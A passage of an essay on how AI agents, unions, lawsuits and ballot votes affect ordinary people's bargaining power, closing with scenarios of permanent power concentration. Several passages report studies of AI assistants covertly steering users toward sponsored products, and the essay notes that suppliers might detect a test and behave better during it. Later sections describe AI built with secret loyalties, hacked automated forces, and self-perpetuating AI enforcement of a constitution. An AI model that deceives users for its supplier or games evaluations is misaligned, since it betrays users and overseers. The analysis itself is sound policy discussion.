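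In Liu's script, an agent can raise the maximum an institution will pay either by presenting evidence that the institution's policy recognises, such as a receipt within the return period, or by taking the complaint to a higher level. Charm and clever wording don't change that maximum. This is an assumption of the design, not a finding, but it seems realistic for refund desks and insurers. Under this assumption, an agent is useful mainly because it can use policies and appeal procedures that somebody else had to establish.

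A company can also respond to agents by changing what it sells and how it sells it. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) built a simulated car-rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by AI models. The contracts included an extra that customers paid for unless they cancelled it online. Renters cancelled in time on 36% of rentals without help and 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them. When half the renters had assistants, those renters saved $13.70 a day if the sellers could not react, and $8.70 after the sellers adapted, mostly by raising the basic rate.

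Assisted renters therefore kept almost two-thirds of the benefit. Almost $4 of the final $8.70 came from ensuring that renters booked a car at all, which sellers had no reason to oppose. Renters without assistants paid about 40 cents a day more, too little to distinguish from no change. Huang and Xiao had expected sellers to recover much more from these renters.

But a seller could defeat the assistant by accepting cancellations only by phone, which cut timely cancellation to 13%. Few sellers in the simulation obstructed customers, perhaps because they could earn a transparency badge that renters valued. The simulated renters also read the terms on 83% of days, while field studies find that no more than 1% of shoppers open a software licence, so obstruction might be more profitable with real customers. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that a platform could block outside agents and make customers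 use its own.

Bargaining agents could also weaken the protection that fixed prices give. In a supermarket, a shopper who never haggles pays the same as a determined bargain-hunter. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the sellers' agents that do best start far above cost and concede slowly, so each buyer pays a different price. When a buyer's agent gives way quickly, it reveals how much its user would pay. If companies replaced fixed prices with negotiation, customers with weak agents could do worse than if nobody had an agent.

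People may also treat an agent worse than its user. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split without the third. Every player was human, but the researchers labelled some as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from giving them smaller shares when they were included. Describing the AI as acting for a human barely reduced the penalty. The penalty might fade as agents become familiar, although it did not shrink over the ten rounds. It would matter most when agents join coalitions with people who bargain for themselves.

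### A skilled negotiator with a poor alternative

A negotiator can improve only their side's share of what the two sides gain by agreeing. In the first example of bargaining, the firm and worker produce 100 together, and the worker could get 20 elsewhere. Suppose an ordinary agent wins the worker half the gain and an excellent one wins three-quarters.

| What the firm gets without the worker | Gain to split | Pay with an ordinary agent | Pay with an excellent agent | Extra pay from the better agent |
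|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| 75 | 5 | 22.50 | 23.75 | 1.25 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The better agent is worth 10 to the worker while the firm needs the worker, but nothing once the firm can do without them. When the firm can get 75 alone, even a perfect negotiator could raise the worker's pay to only 25. Another job or a public payment worth 30 would help more and require no negotiating skill. So AI agents are likely to be most useful to people who already have some leverage, and the experiments mostly involve such people. In Liang and Xu's contracts, for example, the buyer and seller both got nothing if talks failed, so they depended equally on a deal.

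An agent could do more good by improving the worker's alternative. Finding a second employer who offers 35 would strengthen the worker's position more than any haggling could. So would finding an unclaimed benefit or a cheaper flat. This is probably the best argument for using AI advocates, since searching is tedious and people often stop too early. But searching helps only if there is something to find, and sending more applications for a vacancy does not create a second one. Shahidi and colleagues also describe how AI-written job applications, which are easy to produce, can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate.

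Easier searching also helps the companies and landlords that people bargain with. If a firm's agent can interview 500 applicants overnight, replacing a worker costs less, which strengthens the firm's bargaining position. A landlord can screen more tenants, and an insurer can check more claims for reasons to refuse. Whether agents help people overall in such cases depends on which side had more trouble searching before. Households probably did, because large companies already employ people to search for them.

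Coalitions face the same limit. A strike would cost an employer nothing if machines could do the work, however quickly agents organised it. Even then, agents would add to people's leverage if they made it easier to organise boycotts, lawsuits or campaigns to change the law. None of the experiments tested an agent that could organise people in this way, so there is less evidence for this idea, Krier's most promising, than for his others.

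### Agents that serve two masters

The agents discussed so far acted on their users' behalf. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "double agents", which appear to work for the user but also favour the company that supplies them, or its advertisers. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A platform's agent may work better on the platform's own site, but it may also steer people towards the platform's preferred products and leave out better offers elsewhere.

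Chatbots can be very effective at steering people's choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one. With a chatbot that only listed them first, 27% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, 61% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias. Adding a clear warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book to 56%, which was not a significant change.

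The readers may not have lost much. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. Steering costs people more when the sponsored option is more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 models, gently prompted by the company running them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also reports that users can protect themselves by adding a short request of their own. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people have to suspect a problem first, and most people in the book experiment did not.

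Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, because users can easily leave an agent that works against them. But users would have to notice the problem first, and in Project Deal they rated weaker agents' deals just as fair as stronger agents' deals. An agent that quietly favours its supplier would be even harder to detect. Published tests like Liu's could help users compare agents, as crash tests help buyers compare cars, provided that suppliers could not recognise the test and behave better during it.

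The law could also require loyalty to users. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers owe users a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee or lawyer owes. On this view, a developer that puts its own interests above users' interests by shaping its assistant's answers to keep them engaged has a conflict of interest, even if nobody is harmed. Not having to prove harm would help users, because they can rarely prove what a loyal agent would have obtained for them.

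Governments might have to pay for agents for people who cannot afford them. Krier suggests vouchers and compares them to public defenders, the state-funded lawyers who represent poor defendants. A person challenging a benefits decision would then rely on an agent funded by the government they are challenging. Public defenders show that this can work, since they regularly argue against the state that pays them. Professional duties and independent courts support them in this, but governments have often underfunded them.

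## Recent bargaining by workers, patients and voters

Experiments with AI agents leave out strikes, lawsuits and elections, which people still use against real institutions. Since 2023, US workers have gone on strike over AI, patients have used AI to challenge their insurers, and voters have blocked AI data centres. In the workers' disputes, how quickly the employer could manage without people mattered at least as much as whether a machine could do their work.

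### Screenwriters and dockworkers

The Writers Guild of America, the US screenwriters' union, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The studios eventually agreed that AI could not count as a writer, that they would not force writers to use it, and that they would tell writers when material came from AI. They also agreed that when a writer reworked an AI draft, they would pay and credit the writer as though the draft did not exist.

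Studios could not have replaced their writers with AI in 2023. The systems available then could produce pages of dialogue, but not scripts that a studio could rely on. Studios also make their money from copyright, and US copyright law protects only work with a human author.

By the time the writers bargained again in 2026, AI wrote much better and the industry had fewer jobs. Their new contract keeps all the 2023 protections, according to the WGA's summary. The contract also requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary mentions no right to be paid.

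Most minimum rates will rise by about 11% over the four-year contract. The union's priority was its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in extra contributions, although members will also pay more for their cover. The union's president said in WGA (2026) that writers had won this "in the face of industry contraction". The studios wanted a five-year contract and the union usually signs for three, according to Screen Daily. A longer contract extends writers' protection from AI but postpones their next chance to ask for more.

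Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bargained over machines that already existed. Their employers argued that American ports were falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). But rebuilding a terminal around automated cranes takes years, and a strike does damage within days. A three-day strike in October 2024 pushed up shipping prices and left cargo backlogs at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025).

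The two sides then extended their old contract to 15 January 2025, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*. They agreed on automation six days before a second strike could begin. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had supported the dockworkers, writing that the savings from automation came nowhere near the harm it did to American workers, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*.

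The resulting contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030, and employers must consult the union much earlier about new technology they plan to buy. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that "fully automated" means without any human interaction, so a crane that does most of each lift by itself seems to be allowed as long as a person takes some part. Employers gained more freedom to modernise, but they must hire workers when they do.

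Dockworkers also won a 62% pay rise over six years, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. That is about 8.4% a year, compared with about 2.6% a year for the screenwriters' minimum rates. Much of the difference may be unrelated to automation, since shipping companies had made enormous profits during the pandemic. Still, dockworkers won the larger rise even though existing machines could replace them more easily than they could replace screenwriters. Replacing dockworkers requires land, cranes and years of construction, so employers can't do it during a strike.

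Screenwriters may be more exposed in this respect. If AI became good enough to write a usable series, a studio could start using it within weeks because it would not have to build anything first. Writers could then lose their leverage between one contract and the next.

### Employers who could already use AI

Employers can more credibly threaten to use AI on phone helplines because chatbots already answer calls. Workers on a US abortion hotline went on strike in 2026, and AI was among their concerns. Froio and Hurley (2026) report that the workers thought the job was too nuanced for chatbots and said many callers were happy just to reach a live person.

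After nine months of bargaining, the hotline's workers won a three-year contract that prevents it from introducing AI unilaterally, according to their union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The contract gives workers a say over the use of AI but does not forbid it. They may also have succeeded partly because their employer was a charity that exists to help distressed callers, which loses more from a bad chatbot than a company that wants callers to give up.

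New York nurses have had more trouble keeping what they won. They ended a monthlong strike in February 2026 with a tentative deal for a 12% raise and safeguards on AI, according to an Associated Press headline in Fortune. By December, their union was accusing Montefiore Hospital in the Bronx of breaking those safeguards. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that a dozen nurses learned that the hospital was replacing their jobs through a contract with Datavant, a company known for using AI heavily in health care.

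This is the union's side of a dispute, reported by a left-wing magazine, and a dozen jobs are a tiny part of a large hospital's workforce. But it shows how an employer could weaken a protection after agreeing to it. The hospital still needs nurses at the bedside, so a strike would hurt it as much as before. However, most US union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, so the union usually has to take its case to an arbitrator instead. A hospital could also replace workers a few at a time, so no single replacement seemed worth a major dispute.

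| Workers | Main leverage | What they won on AI or automation | How long it lasts | Could the employer already replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | Studios needed scripts | Protection of pay and credit, and notice of licences for AI training | To May 2030 | Not in 2023, but this could change quickly |
| Dockworkers | Cargo had few other routes | No fully automated terminals or equipment | To September 2030 | To a large extent, but only after years of construction |
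| Hotline workers | The hotline needed trained people to take calls | No AI without the union's involvement | Three years | Perhaps for simple calls |
| New York nurses | Hospitals needed bedside care | Safeguards that the union says one hospital has broken | Until the contract expires | Apparently for some jobs, but not at the bedside |

A strike can give an employer a reason to automate. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, US courts have let employers refuse to take back strikers if they had "substantial and legitimate business reasons" for deciding that the jobs were no longer economical. Employers may not single out union organisers. Another OnLabor article argues that AI brought in during a strike should count as replacement labour, and that introducing it permanently to punish strikers would appear to breach an international labour convention. But employers will rarely admit to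 that motive when they can say they introduced the software to save money.

All four groups already had a union when they took on their employers, but most US workers don't have one. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that AI is eliminating office jobs before the people in them see themselves as workers with common interests. Software engineers, for example, may take pride in managing AI coding agents while their firms need fewer engineers. Natali therefore thinks displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaces them.

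The screenwriters show that people in creative, well-paid jobs can organise, but their union dates from the 1930s. A union that formed only after AI arrived would be a better test of Natali's argument. Workers who cannot form a union will also struggle to make an employer hand over shares, as his remedy requires.

### Insurers, patients and prices

Patients have little leverage over an insurer once they are ill, because they cannot easily go elsewhere. They have a contract and a right to appeal, but few use that right. KFF, a health research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Medicare Advantage is the private version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those.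 Insurers therefore reversed about 306,000 refusals, at least in part, and the other 2.9 million stood.

These figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm played a part. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that automation caused the rise. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used a system that let them reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system only had to match a diagnosis against a list, which does not require advanced AI.

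In a 2023 lawsuit, families alleged that more than 90% of appealed UnitedHealth refusals involving an algorithm called nH Predict were reversed. The company denied that the tool decided coverage. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 81.7% figure has the same limitation.

Patients can now also use AI services such as Claimable and Fight Health Insurance, which draft appeal letters from a patient's records and the insurer's rules. Most appeals succeed anyway, so a high success rate would not show that these letters are better than others. AI probably helps more by getting more people to appeal. If patients had appealed half of the refusals in 2023 and won only 60% of the time, because the extra cases were weaker, insurers would have reversed 960,000 decisions, about three times as many as they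 did.

Insurers can respond by automating their side of the appeal. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims worth $1,000 each, and every patient who appeals wins. Reviewing an appeal costs the insurer $150 if a member of staff does it and $5 if an AI system does.

| | Appeals | Claims paid after appeal | Cost of reviews | What the insurer gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients write appeals, staff review them | 12 | $12,000 | $1,800 | $86,200 |
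| AI writes appeals, staff review them | 90 | $90,000 | $13,500 | −$3,500 |
| AI writes appeals and reviews them | 90 | $90,000 | $450 | $9,550 |

When only patients automate, wrongful refusals stop being profitable. When both sides automate, the insurer profits from them again, though far less than before, and 90 patients get their money instead of 12. Patients as a group therefore still gain, provided that the reviews stay honest. If the insurer's AI wrongly rejected half of the appeals, refusing would be worth $54,550. Patients would then need an independent reviewer whom the insurer cannot replace, and better appeal letters would help little. Lawmakers have started to regulate the reviews. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

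Shoppers have different leverage, because they can go to another shop if they notice they are paying more. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning policy group, had several hundred volunteers check the prices of the same groceries at the same shops on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and an item's highest price was up to 23% above its lowest. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, so this was not personalised pricing in the strict sense. It stopped the price tests within weeks of the publicity.

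Shoppers won quickly because an organised test compared hundreds of screens at once. Someone shopping alone sees one price and has nothing to compare it with. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, but customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more than their neighbours.

If personalised pricing spreads, people with few alternatives could lose most. Suppose a seller has no costs, and one customer would pay up to $6 for its product and another up to $4. If the seller has to set a single price, it earns most by charging $4, which saves the first customer $2. With personal prices, it charges them $6 and $4 and keeps the whole gain. But if the first customer would pay up to $10, the most profitable single price is $10, and the second customer buys nothing. Personal pricing would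 let the second customer buy the product for $4. AI assistants that pooled the prices offered to their users could restore some of the protection of a single price.

### Votes on data centres

Voters can delay AI without going on strike, because companies need land, electricity and planning permission for data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres that voters in 10 US states decided on 3 November 2026 (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Opponents won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

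Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned them altogether. Several of the seven Illinois measures were only advisory, so "40 out of 41" overstates how many places now have a binding ban. Opponents were mainly angry about utility bills and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). These were mostly votes about living near a data centre, and people who are happy to use AI might well have voted the same way.

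These wins could last longer than a union contract because they have no fixed end date. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 10,321 to 1,362, and the ban stays until voters reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. But a higher level of government may be able to override a town, and a governor can veto statewide restrictions. Maine's governor vetoed a pause on building data centres until November 2027 that the legislature had passed, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy.

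If one town refuses a data centre, the company can also build in another, which may welcome the tax revenue. Refusals become a serious problem for the company only when many places refuse, which may be starting to happen. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term pauses could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity.

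A ban can protect a town's water and electricity, but it does not bring residents any of the income from AI. A Wisconsin measure gives voters more to bargain with by requiring their approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Developers therefore have a reason to offer lower electricity bills or a payment to the town to win the vote. Voters could also target tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching $3.3 billion, and that Senator-elect James Talarico has called for the state to end it.

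### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Opponents of strict AI laws spent heavily on the same elections, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones, while a rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

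Leading the Future started with about $100 million but achieved little. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network had received no new donations in the quarter before the October filing deadline.

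Hashim writes that the pro-safety groups won big on election night, but they had lost the most expensive fight of the year. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's main AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money may have had more effect on who won the seat than on the winner's views on AI.

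The results do not show that the industry's money is powerless. The Democrats won by a landslide, and most Republicans backed by either network lost, so Graham might have lost whatever anyone spent. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that super PACs for the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. But White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (2026), attributes $170 million of their spending to crypto groups, so the combined record is stronger evidence about crypto than about AI. White adds that much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A few prominent defeats could reduce that fear even if the money had little effect on the results.

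In a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. Candidates still thought the subject would help them. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. The group advocates on this issue, so it had an interest in making it look important, but election campaigns usually test a message before they spend heavily on it.

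Both sides of this contest had funding from the AI industry. Public First has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, while Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Voters benefited from this rivalry because both sides had money to make their arguments. They would have less protection if the companies agreed on what the law should be.

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass tougher AI safety standards early in 2027, including mandatory testing of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign them. Such a law could make AI safer without improving most people's bargaining power, because safety tests do not give workers a share of the profits or a say in whether their employer replaces them.

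### What legislators propose for workers

If people will have less leverage later, they need to use their votes now to secure a share of what AI produces. Few legislators are discussing this. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used AI to search 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total.

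| Response | Examples | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | A say for workers, limits on surveillance, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Parties disagreed mainly about whether to restrain AI. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly treated it as an opportunity. So did the radical right, even though earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for it. The radical left supported restrictions most consistently. Social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards encouraging adoption. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after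 Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year.

The low figure for compensation does not show that governments would refuse to pay it, since many of these countries already have unemployment insurance and few have yet seen large job losses from AI. Some measures that Chueri and Törnberg count as regulation, such as a robot tax or a right to negotiate over workplace software, could also strengthen workers' bargaining power more than a benefit payment would. Speeches are also a weak predictor of laws. Even so, politicians seem to be preparing people to work with AI much more than for a time when few people's work is needed.

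### Why these disputes cannot settle what happens under full automation

People have leverage now, especially where they control a site, a vote or work that an employer cannot quickly replace. But every employer in these disputes still needed people. Even a port with fully automated cranes would have relied on human engineers, lorry drivers and customers with wages to spend. The disputes therefore can't show how an employer would behave if it needed no human workers or customers.

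People who kept their bargaining power also helped those who were losing it. Bedside nurses can strike at the next contract to protect the dozen colleagues whose jobs went to Datavant. Under full automation, no group of workers would still be able to do this.

The data centre votes are more relevant because people can vote without having a job, but these votes also took place while governments still relied on taxes from people's work. They concerned unbuilt data centres, so Ohio's more than 200 existing ones can keep running. The power to refuse is most useful before an AI economy has been built, because shutting down a data centre that a hospital or tax office depends on would be much harder than refusing permission for a new one.

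The screenwriters' and dockworkers' contracts both expire in 2030. If AI and robots can do much more of these workers' jobs by then, the negotiations will show whether unions can keep protections that employers no longer have an economic reason to grant. Losing those protections would be strong evidence that the workers no longer had the bargaining power their labor once gave them, but keeping them would be harder to interpret, because politicians who still needed workers' votes might have supported the unions, as Trump supported the dockworkers.

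## Whether a loss would be permanent

A union that loses its protections against AI in 2030 could win them back if employers came to need its members again, or if voters changed the law. A loss of bargaining power is permanent only if people have no way to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the same test to concentrated power in general, and says that anyone who claims it would permanently disempower people has to explain why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

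If people had a 10% chance in each decade of regaining their position, the loss would have a 35% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.003% chance of lasting a thousand years. To make it permanent, those who benefited would have to push the chance of a reversal close to zero and keep it there.

### What could close off recovery

Inherited fortunes could keep growing once their owners no longer needed workers, but division among heirs and inheritance taxes would reduce what each heir receives. If a family splits its fortune between two heirs every 30 years, the fortune has to grow about 2.3 percentage points a year faster than the economy, after the family's spending, to leave each heir with the same share of total wealth as the parent had. A 40% inheritance tax raises that to about 4 points. Concentrated wealth therefore lasts only while governments keep such taxes low and courts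 enforce property rights. Voters can change the taxes as long as elections still determine who governs, so wealth alone seems unlikely to make a loss of bargaining power permanent.

Longer lives would make a loss of bargaining power more durable. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in its essay *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that death has always limited how long any group's values could last. An owner who never died would not lose a fortune to inheritance tax or to heirs who squandered it.

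Control of force is more dangerous, because it can stop people from changing the taxes. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces might carry out such an order. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes three ways a small group could gain control of these forces. A government could train them to obey one official instead of the law, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or someone could hack them. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but plotters with enough machines would need far fewer people to cooperate.

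A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would still need people to repair and supply them. Those people would have something like the soldiers' power to refuse, though a ruler can bribe or frighten a few hundred technicians more easily than a whole army. Machines that run the same software may also share a flaw that could disable them all. A split among the commanders or an attack by a foreign power could also end the ruler's control.

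Surveillance could stop opponents from organising. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the money and labour a government needs to watch its population, and predictive policing lets it act before an opposition forms. People who expect to be watched and policed in this way tend to censor themselves.

Surveillance doesn't have to be very accurate to break up a secret group. Suppose 20 people are plotting together, and the discovery of any one of them exposes the rest. If each has a 1% chance of being discovered every month, the group has a 30% chance of lasting six months. If each has a 5% chance, the group's chance of lasting that long falls to 0.2%. Surveillance alone can't stop an open protest of half a million people, because they aren't hiding. The government must also be willing and able to punish people in large numbers.

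*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI might make lie detection accurate. A ruler could then screen every official for disloyalty, removing another common cause of a regime's fall. The effect would depend on who had the right to question officials, because a parliament could use the same technology to check whether its generals intended to obey the constitution.

The people in power could also control how the rules can be changed. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a mild version of this to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. In it, Americans still vote, but parties pick their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters are getting richer and go along with it. This could last a long time, but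 an outsider could still end it by winning an election, provided officials counted the votes honestly and let the winner govern.

Forethought's essay describes a loss that would be much harder to undo. Decision-makers write a constitution, train a highly capable AI system to have the goal of enforcing it, and give the system the power to do so. They store copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. This would work only if people could fix an AI system's goals far more reliably than they can today, and if no rival were strong enough to defeat the system. The essay is not very confident that such institutions will appear, but it puts the chance that AI will begin improving itself explosively within ten years at more than one in three.

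An AI-enforced constitution could also protect ordinary people. If it guaranteed everyone a vote and an income, it would solve the commitment problem, because the guarantee would still hold after people lost the bargaining power they had used to win it. Such a system could prevent a loss or make one permanent, depending on who wrote the constitution and whether they still needed anyone else's agreement.

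### Retired people, fallen elites and rivals

Retired people are the best evidence that a group can manage without economic leverage. The commentator Richard Hanania pointed out that people aged 65 and over made up 17% of the US population, while Social Security and Medicare, the main public programmes for them, accounted for about a third of the federal budget.

Retirement may even make people politically stronger. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) presents a model in which old people are more "single-minded" about politics than the young, and reports support for this in surveys from many countries. Pensioners share a desire for bigger pensions, whereas a nurse and a steelworker may want different things from the government because of their jobs.

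But pensioners live among workers who expect the same treatment when they retire and might otherwise have to support their own parents. Pensioners are also growing in number. Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026) links their growing power to so many people now living to 80 or 90 while fewer are born.

Under full automation, almost the whole electorate would live as pensioners do now, so recipients would no longer need workers' votes to win a majority. However, the money would come from the owners of AI, who, unlike today's workers, would not expect to need a public pension one day. The example of pensioners shows that votes can secure an income for people without jobs, but not what would happen if the people paying could ignore election results.

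Elites with enormous advantages have also lost power before. As 80,000 Hours notes, the printing press helped to shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. Monarchs across Europe lost power to parliaments. With the factories, though, a new elite gained first, and ordinary people gained later, partly because that elite needed them as workers and soldiers. If today's AI owners lost power, it might only pass to other owners who needed people just as little.

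AI owners may also be harder to displace than landowners were. They could use their advanced AI systems to develop whatever technology came next, while landowners could not use their fields to design a better steam engine. Forethought's essay adds that the world might eventually run out of major inventions, which have been one of the main things to upset established power.

Rivals are a stronger reason for hope. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. Nobody is close to ruling without rivals today, since no country has more than a quarter of the world's output and no company has even 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. Most people with power also have reason to resist a single ruler, because they would probably lose out.

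Rivals help ordinary people only if at least one of them gains from popular support. Nazi Germany's enemies gained from it, but two states that relied on machines to fight and produce goods might compete for chips and land instead. A political faction might still court the public to beat another faction, as some European parties may have done when they extended the vote to more people, but only where votes affected which faction won. Hadshar also worries that rival powers could agree to divide the world between them and have AI systems enforce the deal permanently.

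### Promises tested in Alaska, Illinois and Detroit

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's income from oil and mineral royalties. Under the formula in state law, Alaska takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that amount equally among eligible residents.

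In 2016, legislators approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker cut it to $695.65 million. Overriding him required the votes of three-quarters of legislators, and they did not hold a vote. One current and two former legislators then sued. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the payment needs a spending decision every year, which the governor can veto. Politicians cannot spend the fund's principal without another constitutional amendment, but the constitution doesn't reserve the income for residents.

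| Year | Paid to each eligible resident | What the formula would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 in energy relief | About $3,500 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 in energy relief | About $3,800 |

The later figures come from the Juneau Empire, Fortune (2025) and the Miami Herald. The dividend has not fallen steadily, since residents got $3,284 in 2022. But the first dividend of $1,000 would be worth about $3,300 in 2025 money, according to another Juneau Empire report, so the 2025 payment was worth less than a third as much. In 2024, the state House rejected an amendment that would have guaranteed payments under a formula. The latest payments began on 1 October 2026 and will go to nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

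Legislators had other uses for the money. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division puts the cost of the $1,000 dividend at about $674 million. A $3,800 dividend would therefore cost about $2.6 billion, in a state that plans to spend $12.8 billion on agencies and services. Alaska has no personal income tax, and smaller dividends have helped it avoid one. The shortfall in 2025 was $2,800 per recipient, regardless of income.

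Alaskans could vote and strike throughout these cuts, so a promised payment can shrink even when people have leverage. Politicians have still paid something every year, probably because almost every voter receives the payment. Without that leverage, Alaskans might have lost it altogether.

The Illinois constitution explicitly protects public pensions. In 2013, the state passed a law to reduce the pensions of public employees who had joined their schemes before 2011. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the law on 8 May 2015 (*In re Pension Reform Litigation*, 2015). The cuts violated the constitution's pension clause and were void, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of the case, *In re Pension Reform Litigation*. Skeel (2015) was surprised by how far the judges went, since they suggested that Illinois could never reduce the pensions of current or retired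 employees, however bad its finances became. Retired teachers can't strike over their pensions, so their legal right outlasted the bargaining power they had at work.

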